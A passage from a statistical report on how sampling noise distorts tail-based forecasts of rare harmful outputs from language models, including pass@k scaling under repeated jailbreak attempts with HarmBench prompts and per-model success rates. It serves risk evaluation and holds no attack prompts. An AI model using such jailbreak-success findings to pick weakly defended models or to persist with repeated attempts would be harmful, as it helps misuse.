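where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial so that Γ(s) = (s − 1)! for whole numbers. The formula requires s to be greater than α and the power law to start well below one expected failure. Dividing by the true share, c · s^(−α), gives the factor by which noise inflates the share of inputs at each estimate:

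s^α · Γ(s − α)/Γ(s) ≈ 1 + α(α + 1)/(2s)

The table gives exact values of this factor and the tail index that evaluators would calculate from the shares at 5 and 20 failures (own calculations).

| True α | Factor at 5 failures | Factor at 10 | Factor at 20 | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 2.42 |

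Steeper tails are distorted more, because each input above a threshold has more inputs just below it that can cross by luck. The factor depends only on the number of failures, so a larger number of outputs, k, helps by producing more failures at the same p. With 500 outputs per input, estimates of 0.02 and 0.1 correspond to 10 and 50 failures. In the example with α = 1, using 500 outputs reduces the fitted index from 1.37 to 1.05 and brings the forecast share above 0.5 to within 6% of the true value (own calculation).

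### What theory says about the far tail

Counts whose expected value varies from one case to the next follow a Poisson mixture. Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues (2023) use the integral above to prove, in *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions*, that if the expected values have a heavy tail with index α, the counts have the same tail index far enough out. The index of 1.37 is therefore a small-count error that disappears among inputs with many failures. Evaluators rarely have enough of those inputs, and p cannot exceed 1, so no input can have more than k failures.

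Valiquette and colleagues show that when the expected values have an upper bound, the tail of the counts behaves much like that of an ordinary Poisson distribution. The largest count then settles on one of two neighbouring whole numbers as the number of inputs grows. The million identical inputs above come close to this, with a largest count of 8 or 9. In such a case the extreme counts come from luck, and the slope fitted to them is little evidence of how p varies.

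An exponential tail lies between these two cases. If p has an exponential distribution with mean 0.01 and k = 100, the true share of inputs above a threshold falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 0.01 the threshold rises. The share of estimates above it falls only by a factor of 2, which agrees with the limit Valiquette and colleagues derive. Noise therefore flattens this tail and raises the forecast. The true worst-query risk for a million inputs is about 0.14. Extending a line in ψ through the shares of roughly one in 130 and one in 1,000 gives a forecast of 0.17 from exact probabilities and 0.24 from estimates (own calculation).

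All three examples agree with a more basic result in *A note on mixed Poisson distributions* (2025), that counts divided by their scale converge to the underlying distribution as the scale grows. Here k sets the scale, and the divided counts are the estimates p-hat. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (Pere, Avelin and colleagues, 2024) gives formal conditions under which errors become too small to affect a tail fit.

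### Level and slope

In an ordinary regression, random errors in the horizontal variable make the fitted line too flat, which statisticians call an errors-in-variables problem. This result doesn't apply to the Gumbel-tail method, even though its horizontal variable, ψ, contains the sampling error. The result depends on noise moving each point sideways without changing its vertical value. In a tail fit, the vertical value is a survival probability calculated from the input's rank among the noisy scores, so noise changes both coordinates.

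Suppose that log S = aψ + b and that each score has an independent normal error e with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An input's noisy score exceeds t when its true score exceeds t − e. The share of such inputs is the average of S(t − e) over all possible errors. Since S is an exponential function of ψ,

average of S(t − e) = S(t) · average of exp(−ae) = S(t) · exp(a²σ²/2)

The factor exp(a²σ²/2) is the same at every threshold, so error with constant variance raises the line by a²σ²/2 on the log scale and leaves its slope unchanged. The forecast for n inputs is then the one that would be correct for n · exp(a²σ²/2) inputs.

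Seismologists obtained the same result for earthquakes, because the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude also falls exponentially with magnitude. Musson (2012), in *The Effect of Magnitude Uncertainty on Earthquake Activity Rates*, gives the formula for the shift in base-10 logarithms, which is equivalent to the factor above. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so errors in magnitude move more earthquakes above a threshold than below it.

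Taroni (2022), in *The effect of magnitude uncertainty on the Gutenberg–Richter b-value estimation*, tested what happens when the error in magnitude is not constant. He simulated sets of 10,000 catalogues with 10,000 earthquakes each, all with a true slope of 1. The standard error was 0.20 below a threshold magnitude and 0.10 above it. When the threshold was just above the lower cutoff of the fit, the fitted slope was about 10% too steep. With errors of 0.25 and 0.05, it was about 15% too steep. When the threshold was a full magnitude unit above the cutoff, the bias was below 3%. The change in error also produced a false hump in the distribution of magnitudes.

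Sampled failure probabilities have this kind of uneven error. For moderate errors, the standard deviation of the estimated ψ is approximately

√((1 − p)/(kp)) / (−log p)

With k = 100, this error is 0.22 at p = 0.01, 0.15 at 0.05, 0.12 at 0.2 and 0.14 at 0.5 (own calculation). It shrinks until p reaches about 0.2 and then grows slowly. If the true tail is straight in ψ, noise therefore steepens the line mostly at small p, and mainly raises its level between 0.05 and 0.5. For a true slope of −8, the estimated share of inputs above p is about 2.0 times too high at p = 0.05 and 1.6 times too high at p = 0.2, but the slope between these points steepens only to about −8.3.

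If the true tail isn't straight, the local slope a also changes along it, and the effect of noise on the fitted slope depends on how the product a²σ² changes. For small p, this product is about α²/(kp), where α is the local tail index. A power law has a constant α, so the product falls as p rises and the fitted tail becomes steeper. For an exponential distribution, α grows in proportion to p, so the product rises and the fitted tail becomes flatter. The identical inputs are an extreme case, because they have no true tail and the whole fitted slope comes from noise.

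The same quantities give the size of the winner's curse for individual inputs. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* presents Tweedie's formula, which calculates the average true value behind an observed one from the distribution of observed values alone. For a straight tail with normal error, the formula puts the average true score |a|σ² below the observed score. With a slope of −8 and k = 100, an input with an estimate of 0.1 typically has a true p of about 0.07. The curve as a whole moves by only half as much, so the true value at the same rank is about 0.085 (own calculation). It moves less because some inputs with a high p get estimates that are too low and drop down the ranking, which partly offsets the inputs that noise has moved up.

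### Evidence from star and X-ray counts

A version of the heavy-tailed example arises when astronomers count sources by brightness. The number of sources brighter than a given level often follows a power law, whose slope depends on how the sources are distributed in space. Maccacaro, Romaine and Schmitt (1987), in *LogN-LogS Slope Determination in Imaging X-Ray Astronomy*, explain that measurement error makes the fitted slope too steep when a survey has a lower brightness limit. Near the limit, positive errors bring more sources into the survey than negative errors remove, because faint sources outnumber bright ones.

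They simulated X-ray images with true slopes of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 and found a much smaller bias than earlier work had found for radio surveys. They attribute the difference mainly to the error distribution, which is Poisson for X-ray counts and normal for radio measurements. Their detection limit also required at least 17 counts above an average background of 13, an excess that random variation rarely produces. An evaluator who fits a tail to inputs with two or three failures has no similar threshold to exclude results produced by chance.

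*Number-Counts Slope Estimation in the Presence of Poisson Noise* (1986) found that the choice of correction makes little difference when sources have a signal-to-noise ratio of at least five. At lower ratios, the correction depends strongly on the exact shape of the error distribution. For a plain count with no background, the signal-to-noise ratio is the square root of the count, so a ratio of five requires 25 failures per input (own calculation). With 100 outputs per input, only inputs with an estimated failure probability of at least 0.25 would reach that ratio.

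The standard deviation of p-hat grows roughly as the square root of p, so a formula that assumes error of constant size is wrong for sampled failure probabilities and can mislead evaluators. *The IMF package* (2026), a software toolkit for modelling the masses of stars, includes one such formula, a power law blurred by normally distributed error. Its documentation warns that constant error is generally a poor assumption for stellar masses too.

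### When noise has the opposite effect

So far constant error has only raised the estimated share of extreme cases, but Musson describes a second group of seismologists who concluded that magnitude error leads to underestimates. Neither group cited the other, and he traces their disagreement to how they obtained the magnitudes. Error in a direct measurement spreads the values out and produces too many large ones. But when researchers use an ordinary regression to convert another measurement into magnitude, the predicted magnitudes vary less than the true ones, and too few of them are large.

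Musson simulated 1,000 earthquake catalogues to compare conversion methods. Ordinary least squares underestimated the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more by 36% on average, while a regression that allows for errors in both variables overestimated it by 32%.

Evaluators would have the same problem if they used an ordinary regression to predict p from a measurement that takes less compute, such as the exact probability of one harmful sentence, or if they replaced each p-hat with the best guess of that input's true value. Moving each estimate to its expected true value removes the winner's curse for single inputs, but the resulting values vary too little. On the straight tail above, each estimate would move down by |a|σ², twice as far as the curve needs to move.

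### Ties and the choice of points

With plain sampling, every estimate is a multiple of 1/k, so the top ten usually contain ties. A typical top ten from the 1,000 identical inputs might have three estimates of 0.05 and seven of 0.04. The Gumbel-tail method gives each of the ten estimates a different rank, but they have only two different scores, so the fitted line passes through the average log survival probability at each score.

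The cutoff at ten also splits the group of about 15 inputs with exactly four failures. Only seven of them enter the fit, and the method gives these seven ranks 4 to 10, although the full group occupies ranks 4 to 18. This makes an estimate of 0.04 look rarer than it is and flattens the fitted line. The table shows the forecast worst-query risk among a million inputs, for which the true value is 0.01 (own calculations).

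| Estimates in the fit | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Three at 0.05, all fifteen at 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Three at 0.05, seven at 0.04 | 0.14 |
| One at 0.06, two at 0.05, seven at 0.04 | 0.18 |

In the last row, one more failure on one input raises the forecast from 0.14 to 0.18. About 41% of such test sets would contain at least one input with six or more failures. All ten estimates can also be equal, as when failures are very rare and every top input has failed exactly once. The scores then have no spread, and the regression has no solution.

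The Hill estimator is also sensitive to ties, because the log distance between two equal values is zero. For the same three estimates of 0.05 and fifteen of 0.04, it gives a tail index of 4.5 with r = 3 and 15 with r = 10 (own calculation), and neither value reflects a real difference between the inputs.

Ties also account for part of the bias in the heavy-tailed example. In the factor 1 + α(α + 1)/(2s), α²/(2s) comes from random error and α/(2s) comes from rounding to whole counts. A count of s or more corresponds more closely to a threshold of (s − ½)/k than to s/k. Seismologists make a similar adjustment for rounded magnitudes. The formula Taroni uses moves the lower cutoff down by half a rounding step. In the example with α = 1, placing the points at 0.015 and 0.095 instead of 0.02 and 0.1 lowers the fitted index from 1.37 to 1.19. The forecast share above 0.5 rises from 0.00012 to 0.00015,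 still below the true 0.0002 (own calculation).

*Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) found that rounding and noise both bias maximum-likelihood fits of power laws and distort tests of whether the data follow one. In its simulations, grouping the values into bins reduced the bias by hiding small errors. With failure counts, the bins would have to be wider than 1/k, which is hard to do with only ten inputs. Sandri and Marzocchi, in *A technical note on the bias in the estimation of the b-value*, found that least-squares fits to earthquake data are biased by cumulative counts and logarithms as well as by measurement error. The Gumbel-tail method uses both cumulative ranks and logarithms.

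Dropping the largest estimates is not a general fix either. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev, 2018) presents a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out the top few values, because corrupted extremes can severely bias the estimated tail index. This method suits data in which only those few values are wrong, but sampling error affects every estimate. In the heavy-tailed example, the distortion is greatest at the lower end of the top ten, which trimming would keep.

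### Effects on the three measures of risk

Noise can raise or lower the forecast of worst-query risk. In the example with identical inputs, it raises the forecast from 0.01 to 0.12. In the heavy-tailed example, the true value for 5,000 inputs is 0.5, but the power law fitted to the estimates gives 0.35. For 200 inputs, the same fit gives 0.033 instead of 0.02 (own calculation). An overestimate that grows with n can also occur without sampling noise. Jones and colleagues reported slight overestimates of this kind in an experiment on automated attacks that used exact probabilities.

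The calculated chance that at least one input exceeds a threshold depends on the estimated share of inputs above it. In the heavy-tailed example, 1% of inputs have an estimate of 0.02 or more, but only 0.5% have a true p above 0.02. With the formula that Angell and colleagues use, the estimated share gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one such input among 100, while the true share gives 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). For the identical inputs, the same calculation gives a 29% chance that at least one of 100 exceeds 0.05, when the true chance is zero (own calculations).

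Whether the forecast behaviour frequency is too high or too low depends on the threshold as well as the distribution. The line fitted to the identical inputs forecasts that one input in 136,000 has p above 0.1, when none does. At a threshold of 0.5, its forecast is so close to zero that the error is negligible in practice. In the heavy-tailed example, the forecast frequency is twice the true one at a threshold of 0.02 and about 40% too low at 0.5.

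Aggregate risk can avoid most of these errors because it depends on the average p, and the plain average of the p-hat values is an unbiased estimate of that. The aggregate risk for n new inputs is 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average p. For 100 inputs with p = 0.01, the aggregate risk is 63%, and noisy estimates of p still average 0.01, apart from random error.

The bias returns when the calculation relies on a fitted tail. In the simulation that Jones and colleagues use, the fitted tail covers the top 0.1% of inputs when m = 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, with p capped at 1, this top 0.1% accounts for about a third of the average p, and a power law fitted to the noisy estimates understates that contribution by about 17% (own calculation). The plain average avoids this bias, but about 37% of test sets with 1,000 inputs would contain no input from the top 0.1%, and sampling more outputs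 per input cannot make up for that.

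## When sampling noise can be ignored: conditions from extreme value theory

Sampling noise distorts a tail fit most when the inputs in the fit have shown only a few failures, and the distortion fades as the counts grow. Several theorems give conditions on how small the errors must be for a fit to noisy values to behave like a fit to exact ones. These conditions apply as the number of inputs grows without bound, so they don't tell us how many outputs are enough for a fit to ten inputs. But they show what that number depends on and lead to a rule of thumb.

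### Errors that are small beside the tail values

Pere and colleagues study the Hill and Weissman estimators when only approximations of the true values are available. Let E be the largest absolute error among the m values, and let U(m/r) be the value that a share r/m of the inputs exceeds, which is roughly the r-th largest. They assume a heavy tail (γ above zero) and let r grow with m, but more slowly than m. If E/U(m/r) shrinks to zero, the Hill estimate converges to the true γ. If √r · E/U(m/r) also shrinks to zero, the Hill estimate has the same limiting normal distribution as with exact values, provided the tail approaches a power law fast enough. The Weissman forecast also keeps its usual limit, under further restrictions on how far it extrapolates.

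The theorem assumes nothing else about the errors, which can depend on the true values and on each other. The proof explains why. If no value moves by more than E, then the r-th largest value can't move by more than E either, even if inputs change places in the ranking. This limits the change in every logarithm that enters the Hill estimator, and adding up the changes gives

|γ̂ from noisy values − γ̂ from exact values| ≤ 2E / (the smaller of the two thresholds)

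where the thresholds are the noisy and exact values of X₍ᵣ₊₁₎. The factor √r enters because γ̂ has a standard deviation of γ/√r even without noise, and the change due to noise has to be small compared with that.

### The number of failures at the r-th largest input

For counts of failures, the typical error at the r-th largest input is about √(p/k), where p is that input's failure probability. Dividing by p and multiplying by √r gives √(r/(kp)), which is small only if kp, the input's expected number of failures, is much larger than r (own calculation).

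With r = 10 and k = 100, an input with p = 0.1 has ten expected failures, so the tenth-largest p would have to be far above 0.1. If "far more" means ten times as many, the input with the tenth-largest p would have to fail on every output. The table shows how many outputs would give that input 100 expected failures (own calculations).

| Tenth-largest p | Outputs per input | Outputs for 1,000 inputs |
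|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The sampled tests described so far fall well short of this. When Jones and colleagues raised k to 500 for some topics, they needed only one failure from the tenth-largest input rather than dozens.

The theorem as stated is stricter than the rule, because E is the largest error among all inputs. In a power-law tail, the input with the largest p usually has this error, and its p is about r^γ times the r-th largest. The condition then requires kp to be much larger than r^(1+γ), which is 100 when r = 10 and γ = 1 (own calculation). But an error in the largest p has little effect on the Hill estimate, because the error is small relative to that p and the estimator uses logarithms.

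A direct calculation suggests that even the simple rule is stricter than necessary. Suppose p follows a power law with α = 1, so the true γ is 1, and evaluators apply the Hill estimator to all inputs with at least a given number of failures. The table gives the average estimate of γ, using the Poisson approximation (own calculations).

| Smallest count in the fit | Average estimate of γ |
|---|---|
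| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

With ten inputs in the fit, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.32 even if every p is exact. When the smallest failure count, s, is ten, the bias is 0.08, a quarter of that standard deviation. The bias falls roughly as 3/(4s), so in this example s has to be large compared with √r, not with r. The theorem's condition is stricter because it covers the case where all the errors push the estimate in the same direction, whereas binomial errors partly cancel. Steeper tails need more failures. With two failures at the tenth-largest input, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example with k = 100, the bias of 0.44 is larger than the standard deviation.

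Pere and colleagues also consider values estimated by Monte Carlo. They estimate the overall size of a random function by averaging its values at k random points. The estimate p-hat is the same kind of average, with each output counted as 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise. Their condition for this case uses only a bound on the variance, so it has to allow for one input in a thousand having an enormous error. For 1,000 inputs, α = 2 and a tenth-largest p of 0.01, it requires k to be far above 3 million, while the rule of thumb requires k far above 1,000 (own calculation). Binomial errors that large are extremely rare, so the rule of thumb is the better guide.

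They note that a Monte Carlo approximation can be exactly zero, but say this is not a problem because nobody would use such a value in practice. That may be true for the functions they have in mind, but in a test for rare failures, most of the estimates can be zero.

Because the theorem assumes a power-law tail, it can apply to p only over a middle range of values.

### How accurate the fit is without noise

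Noise that satisfies these conditions adds little to the error of a fit to exact values, which is already large with ten values. In the limit that Pere and colleagues give, the relative standard deviation of the Weissman forecast is γ · log(rn/m)/√r. For r = 10, γ = 1 and n = 100m, this is about 2.2. An error this large is easier to interpret on the log scale, where one standard deviation is a factor of nine in either direction (own calculation).

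*Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) points out that overestimating α makes extreme events look too rare, by a factor that grows with the size of the event. If the true α is 1 and the estimate is 1.5, the forecast share of inputs with p above 100 times the fit's threshold is a tenth of the true share. Underestimating α leads to needless caution. For an exact power law and r = 10, the Hill estimate of α is at least 50% too high about 14% of the time (own calculation).

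They propose multiplying the Hill estimate of α by a factor 1 − θ to make overestimates less likely. The probability that the reduced estimate still exceeds the true α falls approximately as e^(−r·f(θ)), where r is the number of values used and f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ). They prove that no other estimator that uses the same values and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement can make this probability fall faster without a larger bias. With ten values the protection is modest, since reducing the estimate by a third lowers the chance of an overestimate from 54% to 14% (own calculation).

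That calculation assumes exact values. In the heavy-tailed example, noise also raises the estimate of α, and the increase can exceed the margin. With a smallest count of two, the average γ̂ of 0.56 corresponds to an α of about 1.77. Reducing that by a third gives 1.18, still above the true value of 1 (own calculation).

### Many units with noisy estimates

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate a quantity separately for each of many firms or people and want to know its extreme values. Morozov (2023), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, uses the example of firm productivity, where economists want to know the lowest level at which a firm can survive. They estimate each firm's productivity from a limited number of observations, and the errors that would average out in an estimate of the mean don't do so in the extremes.

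In this report's notation, each of m units has k observations, and the error in each estimate shrinks as k grows, typically as 1/√k. Morozov gives two "tail equivalence" conditions under which the largest noisy estimate has the same limiting distribution as the largest true value. The conditions come from bounds on how far noise can move a quantile.

Let x(s) be the true value that a share s of units exceeds, and let e(u) be the error that a share u exceeds. An estimate above x(s − u) + e(u) requires either a true value above x(s − u) or an error above e(u). The first occurs in a share s − u of units and the second in a share u, so at most a share s of the estimates can be that high. The smallest value of x(s − u) + e(u) over u is therefore an upper bound on the noisy quantile. Large negative errors give a lower bound in the same way. Tail equivalence holds if, for s of about 1/m, the gap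 between each bound and x(s) becomes small relative to the random spread of the largest true value as m and k grow.

These conditions are sharp in the sense that if the upper condition or a slightly weaker version of the lower one fails, the largest estimate has a different limit, or none, for some relationship between true values and errors. An economist rarely knows that relationship, because what makes a firm productive can also affect how accurately its productivity can be measured. For sampled outputs the relationship is known, because p determines the distribution of the error. A failure of tail equivalence is then a warning that the fit may be wrong, and the binomial model is needed to check whether it is.

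Morozov also derives how fast k must grow with m. When the true values have no upper bound and the errors have slightly more than eight finite moments (averages of the error's size raised to a power), it is enough for m/k⁴ to shrink to zero. Meeting this condition with 10,000 times as many units requires k to grow somewhat more than tenfold. If the errors are exactly normal, m can be almost exponentially large relative to k. The requirement is looser when the true values have heavier tails or the errors have lighter tails.

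The condition on k can be much stricter when the true values have an upper bound, as p does at 1. If log S is linear in ψ with slope a, the share of inputs above p falls as (1 − p)^|a| for p close to 1, so the tail has γ = −1/|a|. The moments of the binomial error √k · (p-hat − p) are all bounded, so by Morozov's result k must grow slightly faster than m^(2/|a|). For a slope of −8, m^(2/|a|) is m^(1/4), but it rises to m^(4/3) for a slope of −1.5, where the tail ends much more abruptly (own calculations).

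The growth rate does not determine the right k for a given test set, so the expected number of failures has to be checked separately. For m = 1,000, m^(1/4) is only about 6, but even 100 outputs per input can be too few. In the worked example of the Gumbel-tail method, the tenth-largest p was 0.0001, so that input would have only a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 outputs.

The requirement also depends on how many values enter the fit. Morozov proves that a fixed number of top values, such as ten, keep their usual joint limit under the same conditions as the maximum. When the rank r grows with m, the errors must be smaller by a further factor of about √r. With normal errors and an unbounded tail, it is enough for k to grow slightly faster than r (own calculation from Morozov's formula). This agrees with the rule of thumb that kp should be much larger than r.

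For fixed ranks, Morozov constructs confidence intervals for extreme quantiles from ratios of the top estimates. The unknown scale cancels out in these ratios, and the critical values come from repeated fits to smaller subsets of the units, so γ doesn't have to be estimated. In simulations the intervals performed well when the growth conditions held, but they can be misleading when those conditions fail. The intervals describe only the uncertainty that remains once noise is negligible, and they don't correct for the noise itself.

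An earlier result concerns a quantity that, like p, lies between 0 and 1. In *Estimating long memory in panel random-coefficient AR(1) data*, Leipus, Philippe and colleagues (2019) consider many time series, each with its own coefficient for how strongly an observation depends on the previous one. The distribution of these coefficients near 1 determines whether the series, taken together, have long memory. They estimate each coefficient from its series and then fit the tail near 1. The estimation errors can depend on each other and on the true coefficients in any way, but large errors must become rare fast enough. In the long-memory case, each series must therefore grow in length faster than the number of series grows.

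Leipus and colleagues contrast this with work by Kim and Kokoszka on the Hill estimator, in which the noise doesn't have to shrink. Kim and Kokoszka study values without an upper bound, so noise of constant size eventually becomes negligible relative to the largest ones. Near an upper bound of 1, the error has to be small relative to the distance to 1, which shrinks as the data become more extreme.

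Their estimator also caps each estimated coefficient slightly below 1, because its formula is undefined at or above 1. In their simulations, the cap made no difference when it was close enough to 1. The Gumbel-tail method needs a similar cap, because an input that fails on all k outputs has p-hat = 1 and a score of plus infinity. With k = 100, an input with p = 0.99 fails on all outputs in 37% of tests (own calculation).

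### When the scale of the measurement is unknown

In all these results, more samples per unit eventually make the noise negligible. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) studies a measurement whose resolution can't be improved by taking more samples. Traffic researchers estimate crash risk from near misses, which they score by time to collision, the smallest ratio of the gap between two vehicles to their closing speed, so a score of zero means contact. They reconstruct positions from video with errors of around ten centimetres, whatever the gap. As the gap shrinks, the relative error grows without limit, so the most dangerous encounters have the least reliable scores. Camera calibration also adds a bias, and because the score is a ratio, the total error isn't a fixed amount of noise added to the true value.

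Qi assumes that the density of true scores s near zero is approximately L · s^d. The exponent d describes the shape of the tail, or how quickly encounters thin out as they approach contact, and L describes the rate of dangerous encounters. The analyst sees only the distorted scores, but Qi proves that their distribution determines d. The share of observations within a small distance w of the lowest possible observed score is proportional to w^(d+e+2), where e is an exponent describing the edge of the measurement error. An analyst who knows e can therefore calculate d from the observed exponent.

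The distorted scores don't determine L, or the share of encounters below a fixed true score. If every true score shrinks to three quarters of its value and the measured score becomes a third more sensitive to the true one, the two changes cancel and the observed distribution stays the same. But in Qi's example with d = 1, the share of encounters below the threshold rises from 1/36 to 4/81, an increase of 77.8%. Two road junctions could therefore have the same distribution of measured scores but very different rates of near-crashes, and collecting more of the same data would never reveal the difference.

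Qi's result on shape depends on assumptions about the measurement, including that the lower edge of the observed scores moves nearly in proportion to the true score. In a broader class of measurements, even the shape can't be recovered. Recovering the rate requires outside knowledge of the measurement, called an "anchor". Qi proves that one kind of anchor is sufficient, in which the analyst knows how the measurement behaves, including how the lower edge moves with the true score, and no two distributions of true scores produce the same observed distribution. Whether this kind of anchor is also necessary is an open conjecture.

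Failure counts share only some of these difficulties. For a fixed k, the relative error of p-hat, about 1/√(kp), also grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the fit uses the inputs with the largest p, where this error is smallest. Evaluators can reduce the error by sampling more outputs, whereas traffic researchers can't refine a recorded encounter. The most important difference is that the error distribution is known. Given p and k, the failure count follows a binomial distribution with no other parameters to estimate, and p-hat is correct on average. If every p fell by a quarter, the average p-hat would too, so the two situations in Qi's example would produce different counts. The counts still determine the distribution of p only approximately, because different distributions of p can produce the same distribution of counts when k is finite.

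The binomial formula describes only the failures that the judge reports, however, so the problem of scale returns if the judge's accuracy is unknown. Suppose a judge detects 80% of failures in one model's outputs and 40% in another's, raises no false alarms, and every p is twice as large for the second model. Both models then have exactly the same distribution of reported failure counts. They also have the same tail index, since doubling every p doesn't change the exponent of a power law. But the second model's worst-query risk is twice as high, and if α = 1, twice as many of its inputs exceed any given threshold within the range of the power law (own calculation).

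If the judge also flags a share f of harmless outputs and detects a share g of harmful ones, it flags an output with probability f + (g − f)p. This is the same kind of shift and rescaling as in Qi's traffic example, but here evaluators can measure f and g by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs. Those measurements provide the anchor if the judge's error rates are the same for all inputs. Sampling more outputs per input does not provide the anchor, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags them.

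## The lower tail: inputs that almost never fail, and forecasts over many attempts

The worst-query risk depends on the inputs with the largest p. But a user who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and over many attempts the inputs with a small p also matter. Developers may want to predict how quickly the share of inputs that have never shown the behaviour falls as k, the number of attempts at every input, grows. The inputs with p closest to 0 determine that rate, and most of them have zero counts in a small test.

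This remaining share, R(k), is the average over all inputs of (1 − p)^k, the chance of no failure in k attempts. Most of the literature reports the complement, pass@k = 1 − R(k). The name comes from programming tests, where a pass is a correct program, but in a jailbreaking test a pass is a harmful answer, so a high pass@k is bad. Below, k is the number of attempts in the forecast, and k₀ is the number of outputs that evaluators sampled for each input.

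For k up to k₀, evaluators can estimate R(k) without fitting a curve. The share of inputs with zero counts is an unbiased estimate of R(k₀). For smaller k, they can average, across inputs, the chance that k outputs picked at random from the k₀ include none of the S failures. Putting p-hat into (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* An input with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 attempts, but the estimate from p-hat with k₀ = 100 averages 53% (own calculation). Noise in p-hat therefore makes inputs look more resistant to repeated attempts than they are.

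### How exponential decay turns into a power law

For a single input with failure probability p per attempt, the chance of no failures falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The average over many inputs can fall much more slowly, because inputs with a large p fail early and the remaining inputs have a smaller and smaller p.

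Suppose that close to zero the density of p is about C · p^(b−1), with b above zero. (This b is unrelated to the intercept in the Gumbel-tail method.) If b = 1, the density is level near zero. If b is below 1, the density rises towards zero, so inputs crowd together there. For large k, inputs with p well above 1/k contribute almost nothing to R(k), and for the others (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

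R(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The inputs that have not failed after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k, and their share is roughly proportional to k^(−b). Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if b = 1, four times as many if b = 0.5 and about ten times as many if b = 0.3 (own calculation).

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result in both directions. If the density has this form near zero, apart from a term that vanishes faster, then −log(pass@k) approaches C Γ(b) k^(−b) for large k. This matches the law for R(k), because the two quantities are nearly equal once pass@k is close to 1. Conversely, if −log(pass@k) approaches A · k^(−b), then the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1). The converse requires that no group of inputs has p exactly zero, and that the density is continuous near zero and does not oscillate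 wildly there.

If all inputs have the same p, or if every p lies above some positive minimum, R(k) falls exponentially. A finite test set in which no p is zero always has such a minimum, so power-law decay on a fixed set of inputs must eventually become exponential.

The exponent b describes the smallest values of p, and the tail index α describes the largest. Neither determines the other, so fitting the ten largest estimates does not help forecast R(k) at large k.

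### Exponents from maths problems and jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted −log(pass@k) = a · k^(−b) to two existing data sets. For the first, Brown and colleagues had sampled 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, using the Pythia family of open models. For the second, Hughes and colleagues had made up to 10,000 attempts to jailbreak each of several better-known models with 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench. The exponent b ranged from 0.194 to 0.370 for the Pythia models, rising with model size, and from 0.256 to 0.492 for the jailbreaks. The last column of the table gives the values of some of their fitted curves at k = 10,000 (own calculations).

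| Model | Task | Exponent b | Fitted pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Maths | 0.194 | 26% |
| Pythia 12B | Maths | 0.370 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Jailbreaks | 0.256 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Jailbreaks | 0.395 | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | Jailbreaks | 0.492 | 96% |

The theorems describe the case where pass@k is close to 1, and some of these fits are far from that. For Pythia 70M at 10,000 attempts, the fitted curve implies that R(k) is falling only as about k^(−0.09), half as fast as the exponent of 0.194 would give (own calculation). The 0.194 exponent summarises the curve over the tested range and is weak evidence about the density of p near zero.

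Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, because its −log(pass@k) fell faster than any power law. Every prompt jailbroke it within 10,000 attempts, so the test set had no group of inputs with p close to zero to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each input separately and found the expected exponential decline. This check is weaker than it looks because their estimate for each input depends only on S and k₀. Unless S is very small, the curve will look roughly exponential whatever the data. A better argument for exponential decline is that outputs sampled separately from the same prompt are independent by design.

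That argument also bears on a rival explanation. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already modelled Brown and colleagues' data with a spread of probabilities and found exponents of about 0.35. He also showed that a model in which all inputs have the same p, but attempts are correlated, could produce similar curves at large k. The correlation makes k attempts worth fewer than k independent ones. He presents this model only as an effective description.

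In the jailbreak data, p-hat is too high on average because Hughes and colleagues stopped testing a prompt once an attempt succeeded. If they had made attempts one at a time, the average estimate for an input with p = 0.01 would have been 0.047 (own calculation). They used batches of 60, which should reduce the bias. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that early stopping explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less well for jailbreaks than for maths.

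### Regression and binned estimates

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared three ways to forecast pass@k from a small number of attempts. They had stored results for 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from Code Contests (programming), MATH and AdvBench (harmful requests). They gave each method a small part of these attempts and compared its forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 with the values from all 10,000. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the budget: 1 to 100 attempts per problem, 10 to 1,000 attempts in total, and 10,000 in total for the main comparison, which would be about 78 per problem for 128 problems.

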